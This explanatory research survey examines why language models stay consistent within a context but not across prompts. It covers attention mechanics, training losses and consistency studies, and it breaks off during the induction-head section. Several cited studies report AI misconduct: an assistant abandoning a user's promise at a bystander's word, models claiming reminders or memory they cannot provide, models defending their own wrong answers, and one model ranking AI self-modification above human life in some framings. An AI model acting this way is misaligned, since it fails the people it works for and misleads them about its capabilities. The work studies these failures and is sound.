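# Do self-attention and next-token training explain why language models favour consistency within a context over general principles?

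## What the question means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the rest and repeats the process. Most well-known models are transformers, a design from 2017, and their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of human writing. These models tend to stay consistent with the text they are given, but may well answer differently when the same principle is at stake in a separate conversation. Some writers attribute this to self-attention, the operation that moves information from one part of a text to another within a transformer. Others attribute it to the training on prediction, the human text, or what developers do or fail to do afterwards.

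A promise illustrates the pattern. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office chat channel with an AI assistant. Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant replies that it will. Later Bob, a colleague, tells it not to. In one episode, the assistant's instructions include a policy that only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model acting as the assistant, wrote to Alice, learned that she still wanted the room, and told Bob so. It went on answering other people's questions and booked Maple when the agenda was final.

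Now start again with an empty history and leave the policy out. In runs of this kind GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise 83% of the time when a colleague directly cancelled it, mostly without asking anyone. Bob had no more say over Alice's room in the second conversation than in the first. (A manager's say is murkier. Without a policy Wei and colleagues saw no single right answer there, and they left those runs out of nearly all their scores.)

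Experiments with strategic games give similar results. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models announce a move before making it, and the same model was perfectly honest in some games but deviated from its announcement almost every time in others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models deviated in an average of 56.6% of scenarios in one-shot games. But Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, so it is hard to call a deviation a breach unless the rules say whether announcements are binding.

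### Consistency and principle

An answer has within-context consistency if it agrees with what the same context already says or implies. A model has cross-prompt consistency if its answers in separate contexts agree with each other under one stated principle. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on within-context consistency in Alice's channel and badly on cross-prompt consistency.

Researchers have not agreed on these or any other definitions. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to two prompts that mean the same, while logical consistency means avoiding contradictions. *SaGE* (2024) defines moral consistency as preserving "non-contradictory moral values across different types of situations". This definition is the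 closest to this report's question, but it does not specify which values.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models stay consistent within one ethical stance across separate prompts. In one scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her dead husband, and her child says that he is at the grocery store. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following at the expense of a duty to protect a vulnerable person. Because both prompts appeal to duty, the researchers classed both as deontology, the ethics of rules, and expected the answers to agree. But truthfulness and protection are different duties, so a model whose answer changes with the duty in the prompt has not obviously violated either. The rule about who may release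 a promise is a better test because it specifies what to do in each case.

From here on, a principle means a rule that fixes the right answer across many cases, including cases where the answer must change. A model that always gives the same answer is therefore not necessarily following a principle. If it keeps a promise no matter who cancels, it will be right when the person cancelling has no say over the promise and wrong when they do. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, dropped the promise in only 18% of runs when a colleague or bot with no say over it cancelled. But it also carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. In the transcripts, the model acknowledges her cancellation and then books the room a few turns later.

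Other simple rules also get some cases right by accident. The comparison below, from Wei and colleagues, assumes that the policy is in force.

| Who cancels | Rule about promises | "Last speaker wins" | "Higher rank wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | keep | keep | keep |
| Alice | drop | drop | drop |
| A colleague Alice named to decide | drop | drop | keep |
| Alice's manager | keep | drop | drop |
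| Some other colleague | keep | drop | keep |

The three rules give different results only in the middle rows and the last row, so all three would score perfectly on a test made of the first two rows.

A proper test therefore needs repetition and variation. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using both identical prompts in fresh contexts and minimally altered versions that change one relevant feature. In a scenario from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for example, you have promised to drive your brother home from hospital after minor surgery. One would ask the model about this several times, then try two altered versions. Adding a tempting invitation for the same afternoon should not change the answer, but a message from the brother that he has found another lift and doesn't need you should.

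The repeats are there because models can give different answers to identical text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that surface rewording flipped 7.5% of judgements, largely within the variation between repeats, while shifting the point of view flipped 24.3%. The experiments in *SaGE* found no direct relation between consistency and accuracy, so consistent answers may still be wrong. The goal is closer to moral competence, which Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define in *Discerning What Matters* as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles.

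### Tokens, context and weights

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next token: instructions, conversation and its own output so far. Its maximum length is called the context window. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, input, output and intermediate reasoning tokens all count towards that maximum.

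A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that then stay the same for every prompt. The model's output depends on its weights, its context and some chance, because the software usually picks the next token at random according to the computed probabilities.

Consistency within a context and general principles correspond to two ways of learning. In-context learning uses information or examples in the prompt without changing the weights. In-weights learning stores information in the weights through training. GPT-6.1 Sol got the policy about cancellations from the context. When the policy was missing, any rule about who may release a promise had to come from the weights.

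### How self-attention works

Inside a transformer every token position carries a vector, a list of numbers that one layer after another revises. Self-attention is the operation that lets each position draw information from other positions in the context, in learned proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote it as

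Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying a position's vector by three learned matrices gives a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file and the value like the file's contents. Q, K and V stack these vectors for all positions, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions, which is high where a query matches a key. A larger d produces larger scores, and dividing by √d corrects for that. For each position, softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive proportions that add up to 1. Multiplying by V mixes the values in those proportions.

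Suppose that d is 64, as in the original model, and that one position's query scores 32, 8 and 0 against three keys. Dividing the scores by √64, which is 8, gives 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives proportions of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (which sum to slightly over 1 because of rounding). The position receives a mixture that is nearly all the first value. If the second scaled score were also 4, the first two values would each get about half. Without the division by 8, the second and third values together would get less than one part in ten billion.

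A transformer runs several such operations in parallel, eight per layer in the original, and stacks the layers. A feed-forward network between them processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attention as a content-addressable memory, which retrieves information by matching content rather than by location. The three matrices are weights that stay the same across prompts, while the proportions are recalculated for every context. Nothing in the formula compares an answer with an earlier statement and favours agreement. The matrices' learned values determine whether the position where the assistant decides what to do draws mainly on Alice's request or on Bob's cancellation.

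The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a proportion of exactly zero. The mask allows a model to train on whole documents without seeing the tokens it has to predict.

State-space models compress past text into a fixed-size state instead of using this lookup. They update the state with each new token, much like the older recurrent networks that the transformer replaced. If the state no longer contains Alice's request by the time Bob speaks, the model cannot retrieve it.

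### What training does

Next-token training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token given the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum covers a very large number of documents, and no term compares predictions in one document with predictions in another. But the model uses the same weights for all of them, so learning a rule that improves prediction in many documents lowers the total loss. The formula alone doesn't require the model to learn general principles or prevent it from doing so.

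Pretraining is the first and largest stage, on a broad collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns grammar, facts and much of what people have written about promises at this stage. Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers train the model on instructions, human preferences between answers, written principles, or reasoning that is rewarded when the result is correct. Nokhiz and colleagues mention two well-known examples: InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles. They complain that such work mostly evaluates whether a model can produce plausible moral judgements, not whether those judgements agree across contexts.

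Masked training, the main alternative to next-token training, hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them from the visible tokens on both sides. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the causal mask. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the share of hidden tokens varies at random from none to all.

### Four suspected causes

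Arguments about this subject often treat "the transformer" or "next-token prediction on human text" as one thing. There are at least four candidates, and each calls for its own experiment:

1. The attention operation. To test it, replace attention with something else, such as a state-space model, and keep the text and the loss.
2. The form of the loss. Replace next-token training with masked training, and keep the text and the architecture.
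3. The text. Keep the architecture and the loss, and train on writing that applies its principles more evenly, or less evenly, from one document to the next.
4. Post-training. Start from one pretrained model and vary only what comes after.

The phrase "next-token training on human text" covers two of the four causes, and evidence that human text is responsible would not show that predicting the next token is. Some causes are also hard to separate experimentally. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who were studying how much models learn from limited data, came close to changing only the loss, keeping the transformer backbone, corpus and training settings the same. But masked training needs attention in both directions, so changing the loss also meant removing the causal mask. Post-training overlaps with the second cause too, since training on example conversations commonly uses the same next-token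 loss on different text.

The candidate explanations can also be true together. Attention might make earlier text easy to use, while human writing makes that text useful for predicting the next token. In that case, removing either one would weaken the model's preference for consistency.

### What separate prompts share

A deployed model with fixed weights and no memory tool carries nothing from one prompt to the next, whatever its architecture. A state-space model, for example, starts each new prompt from the same initial state and has no more information about the previous user than a transformer does. So although attention works on the context and each new prompt is a new context, these facts don't show that self-attention is why a transformer stays consistent within a context but not across contexts.

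OpenAI's documentation calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". A model seems to remember the start of a chat because it reads the earlier messages again with each new one. The developer can resend those messages, or OpenAI can store the conversation and supply it automatically. Either way, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

Memory between chats requires extra machinery, such as a tool that writes notes and another that fetches them into a later context. Models' statements about whether they have it are unreliable. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as reminding the user tomorrow or remembering an allergy for next time, with no tools and no information about their situation. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised or claimed actions they had no means of carrying out in 45.9% of responses,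 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. A model's assurance that it will apply a rule in future conversations is therefore very weak evidence that it will.

Consistency across prompts is still possible, because separate prompts share the same weights. A pocket calculator adds by the same rules every time, even though it keeps nothing from one sum to the next. Weights can hold a principle in the same way, and GPT-6.1 Sol seems to hold part of one. With no policy in the prompt, it never carried out a promise after Alice or her delegate had cancelled it. When Alice cancelled and a bystander then said to go ahead, it acted on the bystander's word in 8% of runs, compared with 67% to 100% for the five other models. Several narrower habits could produce the same behaviour, so these results don't show that the model holds the principle.

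GPT-6.1 Sol gave way to colleagues and bots without asking 28% of the time. Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only they or someone they name can release it, cut this rate to 7%. The model could therefore apply the principle when the context supplied it. The question is why training produced a model that applies this principle so unevenly unless the prompt states it.

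## How consistent models are within a context and across prompts

Researchers usually measure consistency by asking a model related questions in separate prompts and counting how often its answers disagree. Unlike the promise experiment, these tests have no stated rule.

A model can give different answers to the same question for several reasons. One is chance in the choice of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings let it take less probable ones more often. Another is wording, when two prompts mean the same thing but are phrased differently. A third is framing, which changes more than the phrasing. The same question may be part of a different task, come with a different argument, or emphasize a different detail.

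The disagreement does not necessarily violate a principle. If a model lets Bob cancel Alice's room in one run out of five, purely by chance, it violates the rule about promises in that run. But preferring Kenya's culture in one text and Canada's in another is a violation only if someone can name the rule that the model broke.

### Chance, wording and framing

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudεs*, used one test to measure the effects of chance, wording and framing. They asked models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. Fifteen countries made 105 pairs, and the researchers repeated each question 20 times. The question either stood alone or came up while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompts named the task but did not ask the model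 to play a character.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each comparison tests whether the pattern of winning countries for one trait, such as vibes, differs between two settings by more than chance would explain.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37% |

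The test has a 5% threshold, so it can flag about one comparison in 20 even if nothing has changed. Temperature therefore had no visible effect, and three flagged comparisons in 30 could also be due to chance. The writing task clearly had an effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* found the same order for moral verdicts.

Across all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, the writing task shifted 111 of 300 comparisons, again 37%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, shifted in 15 of its 60 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33. These figures count comparisons with a detectable shift, not answers that changed, and with so many repeats, even fairly small shifts can be detected. The researchers had also excluded the roughly 20% of trials in which swapping options A and B changed the model's choice.

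Most of the questions were matters of taste, but life expectancy is a matter of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about it still shifted between 6 of the 10 pairs of settings, so it cannot have been right in every setting. The errors were probably small, because answers on the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, were fairly stable overall. On those traits, the gap in average rank between the Global North and the Global South (roughly, richer and poorer countries) moved by only 0.4 places from one setting to another, compared with 1.9 on matters of taste.

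All five models also shifted in the same direction, leaning towards the Global South when writing the video blog and towards the Global North when asked the question alone. A question asked alone is therefore a framing with its own slant, and most tests of consistency ask questions this way.

Models' factual answers are also more consistent when only the wording changes than when the prompt changes more substantially. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, studied the mistakes of gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A repeated mistake is better evidence of a single stored belief than a repeated correct answer, since correct answers can agree simply because they are correct. The mistakes stayed the same when the phrasing or even the language changed, but prompts that differed substantially while relying on the same information often got inconsistent answers.

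In some tasks, it is clear what counts as a contradiction. If point A is left of B and B is left of C, then A must be left of C. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tests models on comparisons of this kind and on questions about family trees. All the smaller models it tested were highly inconsistent. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both now old, did better but still contradicted themselves at times. The result matters mainly because it rules out the explanation that models contradict themselves only where people disagree with each other.

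### Contradictions between moral judgements

Contradiction rates reached 78% in the study by Nokhiz and colleagues, which supplied the example of the mother with dementia. For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote three prompts for each of three ethical stances: deontology, utilitarianism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and virtue ethics (which looks to the character of the person acting). They gave all 36 prompts to three models. Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini then translated each answer into modal logic, a notation with symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "obligatory". The researchers compared the translations in pairs to find contradictions.

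The 78% figure comes from seven of nine pairs, all from the dementia scenario under deontology. Adding up the published results for every scenario and stance gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. In four of the twelve combinations of scenario and stance, no model contradicted itself.

Some of the 19 are doubtful. In one worked example, Llama-3.1-8B calls the lie to the mother complex in both answers. It concludes in one that correctness depends on motivations and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term consequences. The researchers counted a conflict because one answer describes the basis of a decision and the other states an obligation. Someone asking for advice would probably think the model had given the same noncommittal answer twice.

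In another example, Llama is assigned utilitarianism and given two prompts about a library budget. In one prompt, funding small rural branches produces a huge gain in benefit. In the other, spreading money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Llama endorses funding the rural branches in the first case and allows that favouring the busy ones may be justifiable in the second. A utilitarian ought to answer these prompts differently because the outcomes differ, so counting the answers as a contradiction penalises the model for something its assigned principle requires.

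The models were also small, with 7, 8 and 20 billion parameters (weights). The researchers collected only one answer per prompt, so we can't tell the effect of framing from chance. The study does show small models following the argument in the prompt. Llama, for example, leaned towards leniency when shown mercy as a virtue, then found dismissal defensible when shown steadfastness. But the study is poor evidence of how often models in general violate a principle.

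### Utility Engineering and its critics

Other researchers have found considerable consistency. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore and colleagues, 2024) found models relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's models number sequences with more than one defensible continuation (1, 2, 4 could continue with 7 or 8). Average self-consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, far above what random choice would produce, and more capable models were more consistent. Kerche and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini using 20.3 million comparisons between places. Trhlik and colleagues report that the audit found 97% consistency when it repeated questions with the options swapped.

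Mazeika and colleagues (2025) went furthest, in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as lives saved, money received or debts owed, and then tried to describe each model's choices with one set of numbers. The method gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

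where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If A's average utility is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the value is 1/√2, about 0.71, and the model should choose A about 76% of the time. The numbers fit badly if choices run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted language models' preferences well, and fitted those of larger models better. Models from different developers also converged on similar utilities. The preferences held when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, capitalised differently or preceded by unrelated text. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

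If that is right, models carry something general from prompt to prompt, and the complaint that they lack stable principles is overstated. Critics have challenged this claim by changing the framing of prompts instead of the wording, and by asking whether the fitted preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They ask the second question because almost any fixed set of choices can be fitted with some utilities if leftover inconsistencies count as random variation.

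For the first test, Trhlik and colleagues took 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering* and placed choices between them in the same writing tasks as before. The rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order, so Mazeika and colleagues seem to have been right about the large differences. Nuclear war, for example, stayed near the bottom whether the model was writing a school essay or a Reddit post.

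Finer distinctions were not consistent across tasks. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, though each outcome had ten chances to do so. Exchange rates between outcomes also varied. If saving a life has a utility of 4 in one region and 2 in another, the exchange rate is one life in the first region for two in the second. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat exaggerates the effect of context, because measurement error alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Between two settings, the exchange rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

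One result is hard to attribute to fine distinctions. In six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was working on a school essay. It did so in two regions when working on the video blog, and in none in the other three settings. A rule that put human life first would give the same answer everywhere. But nobody gave the model a rule, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to establish whether its preferences had changed or only its guess about what the essay's author would want to argue.

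Larger models were not less sensitive to the writing task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive in both experiments and Llama-3.1-8B the least, the reverse of what one might expect from *Utility Engineering*. (A weak model may also be steady because it largely ignores the task.) Trhlik and colleagues point to a related finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

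### Value ladders

The second test, from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's *Incoherent Values?* (2026), uses the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

*Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property. It kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after human review and an audit by GPT-5.5. In one ladder, the middle step is a human who is happy for ten minutes, the bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

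Comparing two steps of the same ladder was easy, and models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. Write p_1 for the share of trials in which the model chose the lowest step over a given outside statement, and so on up to p_7. A coherent model should satisfy

p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_7

Only 59.5% of these curves did. For example, the open model GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between each step of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. Its chance of choosing the human's happiness fell between the third and fourth steps, and again between the sixth and seventh, although the seventh is plainly better than the sixth.

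This is a better test than prompts that each argue for a different duty, because the ladder determines which way the answer should move. A curve can fail the test without the model contradicting itself, so the 40.5% of cases that fail need not be contradictions. Suppose a model chooses the third step over the alligator in 90% of trials and the fourth in 85%. The curve fails because the rate falls, but the model still prefers both steps to the alligator. A cycle would require the rate to fall from above one half to below it. Curves that move steadily in one direction also fitted the results closely, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit), so most of the departures were probably small.

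The measure can also be too lenient, because a curve that stays flat never falls and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning switched on, but its curves were notably flat. Only 58% of them showed a significant trend, the lowest share of any model. It had also written the ladders, which may have raised its score.

With those cautions, the scores give little support to the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. With reasoning, they scored 58.6% and 74.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller and older, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are 2026 models that their developers have since replaced, so the scores may not apply to current models.

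GLM-4.5 Base, a model with pretraining only, scored 10.1% and GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5%, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers scored the base model from its exact token probabilities and the others from 20 counted choices. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a minute dip makes a curve fail, while a count out of 20 often misses a dip that small. The base model's curves had an R² of 0.964, slightly higher than the Hybrid's. Post-training may still explain some of the gap.

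The ladders do show that some inconsistency remains after chance, wording and disputed values have been largely ruled out. They also show that the choices follow a pattern. The researchers used a step's position on the ladder to predict choices they had held back, and could tell a choice for the ladder statement from a choice against it 92% of the time, compared with 66% after shuffling the steps. Models seem to have a general tendency towards better outcomes, but they apply it too imprecisely for it to be a stable utility function.

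### When the answer ought to change

Some variation in a model's answers across prompts is appropriate. Someone who would never smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child, and many people would think better of them for it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on 22 models.

Their dilemmas set a moral rule against some benefit from breaking it. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then either spelled out the benefit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), described the suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), or replaced the strangers with someone close to the decision-maker, such as family. The available actions stayed the same. Each model answered each version 60 times in isolated sessions, with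 varied question formats and orders, to average out the effects of chance and wording.

In the original versions of the dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The changes made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that initially followed rules strictly shifted about as much as the others, so a high score on a fixed set of dilemmas is a poor predictor of how a model will respond when the details change. Newer proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models from some other developers shifted more.

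People's judgments also shifted, by roughly as much as the models' did. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, putting someone close in danger raised approval of rule-breaking by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and an explicit benefit by 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit, which had the smallest effect on people. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not reliably shift in the same scenarios as people did.

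Humans may be the wrong standard. Sauter and Schirmer argue that the right amount of sensitivity depends on the job. A model used for legal work might need very little, while a personal assistant might need to consider its user's relationships. They also found they could raise or lower the sensitivity by adjusting a model's internal activations as it ran.

In the position paper *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They want consistency to be a norm that good reasons can override, provided the model makes those reasons transparent.

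I think this applies to some of the measurements but not others. Whether it is right to save one's family before strangers depends on whether the governing principle is impartial, so nobody can score the answer unless the principle is stated. But the fact that an answer will appear in a school essay is hardly a reason to rank an AI's modification above a human death, and it is no reason at all to get life expectancy wrong. In the promise experiment, the rule itself specifies which changes matter, so context does not justify a model's letting a bystander cancel the promise.

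### Agreement within one context

Models also stay consistent with what their context already contains, sometimes even when they could recognise it as wrong in another context. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) is an early demonstration. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would commit to a wrong answer, for instance about whether a number is prime, and then make a false claim to justify it. When asked about that claim in a separate session, they could often recognise it as wrong.

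This is close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of consistency, because the model and the claim are the same and only the earlier text differs. The model justified the wrong answer when it was in the context, but often judged the claim correctly when it wasn't. These models are more than three years old, and many later ones reason at length before answering, so they don't have to answer first and explain afterwards.

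Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in long tasks made of simple steps. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own mistakes, and making the model larger did not remove the effect. Reasoning models did not show it, even though they also read their own output. They are an important exception to any explanation that treats the influence of earlier text as unavoidable.

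Models are less consistent with their context in other settings. Qwen3.5-9B made bookings after Alice had cancelled, which shows that a model may not act on even a plain statement in its context.

Questionnaires give less direct evidence. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) had models rate statements such as "Tends to find fault with others" from 1 to 5. They asked one question at a time, kept the earlier questions and answers in the context, and repeated the questionnaire in 250 different orders at temperature 0. The order affected the answers, which can happen only if earlier turns influence later ones. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

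The researchers also compared runs that kept the conversation history with runs that asked each question in a fresh context, this time varying the wording. Keeping the history made models below 50 billion parameters vary much more between runs. The four models above that size varied less. The result for small models is a loss of predictability over a conversation, as Tosato and colleagues say, but it could also come from consistency within each conversation. If models keep later answers consistent with earlier ones, a small difference at the start will affect the answers that follow, and separate conversations will diverge while each stays consistent. The study measured variation between runs but not agreement within them, so its results can't show whether this happened.

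Reasoning had the opposite effect here from its effect on GPT-5.4's ladders. It increased the variation between runs in most models, even as they became more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, where chance can make two chains of reasoning diverge, while Ajayi and colleagues used 0. Reasoning made only a marginal difference in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, so these studies don't show a single effect of reasoning on consistency.

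These experiments use different tasks and units, so subtracting one percentage from another would not measure a preference for context. The promise experiment comes closer to measuring this because one rule applies throughout, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it much better when the prompt stated it. However, the experiment covers only one rule in one simulated office.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. They didn't test this, because all the open models in the study are transformers and there was no other architecture to compare them with.

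## The case that self-attention is the cause

The architectural explanation starts from the fact that a transformer has much more direct access to its context than to anything it learned in training. When the office assistant decides whether to book Maple, it can draw directly on Alice's exact words, whether they are ten tokens back or ten thousand. If the prompt states the policy on cancellations, the assistant can draw on that just as directly.

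A rule learned in training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and has no position in the text that the model can attend to. To apply the rule, the model has to treat this conversation as a case of someone releasing another person from a promise, and small differences in wording or setting can change whether it does. If this is right, the model's design makes consistency across prompts harder than consistency within a context.

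The best evidence for this view comes from induction heads. A head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, and an induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a context mentions the "Maple Room" early on and ends, some sentences later, with "Maple". Call the two tokens A and B. The sequence is A B … A, and copying would continue it with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this continuation:

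1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the position just before it. It adds to B's vector a record that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain this record. The key at B matches, so softmax gives B most of the attention.
3. The value at B carries B's identity, and the head's output raises the score of B as the next token. "Room" becomes more likely.

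Without the previous-token head, a query for "Maple" could match only the earlier "Maple" itself, and copying that would give "Maple Maple". This is why the mechanism normally needs two layers.

The steps work for any A and B, including meaningless ones. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much attention each head puts on the token that followed the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 out of 1 for the best heads in eight small open models, while a random head would score about 0.01.

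### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models use context by how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads formed. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their gap stayed small.

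The timing could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They replaced each key with a learned mixture of itself and the key before it:

k_j → s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. Each key now includes the previous token without help from an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training.

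The most direct evidence came from ablations, in which researchers remove part of a trained model and run it again. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gap. In small models that also had feed-forward networks, the heads clearly contributed, but the ablations only suggested that they accounted for most of the gap. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for those models was correlational, based on about 15 snapshots of each model during training, and they pointed out that another mechanism could have formed at the same time as the induction heads.

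They also found that copying can make a prediction worse. The first Harry Potter book mentions Mrs Dursley twice before it mentions Mrs Potter. After the jump, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they gave too much probability to another "Dursley".

Repeating a word is different from agreeing with a statement. If the assistant has written "I will book Maple", literal copying makes "Maple" more likely after the next "book", even if the new sentence begins "I will not book". But some induction heads match more than literal words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the corresponding word in another language when the text contained a translation. Another matched invented phrases by category, such as a month followed by a fruit, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Olsson and colleagues presented these examples as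 anecdotes that make a broader role for induction heads plausible.

### Which heads matter in larger models

Later ablations seem to disagree about how much induction heads matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. But in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing only the five strongest induction heads cut the benefit a model got from repeated text by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 medium and large, where other parts of the model compensated.

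The results also depend on the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and asked it to complete an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so they no longer taught the task. They then replaced a single head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer.

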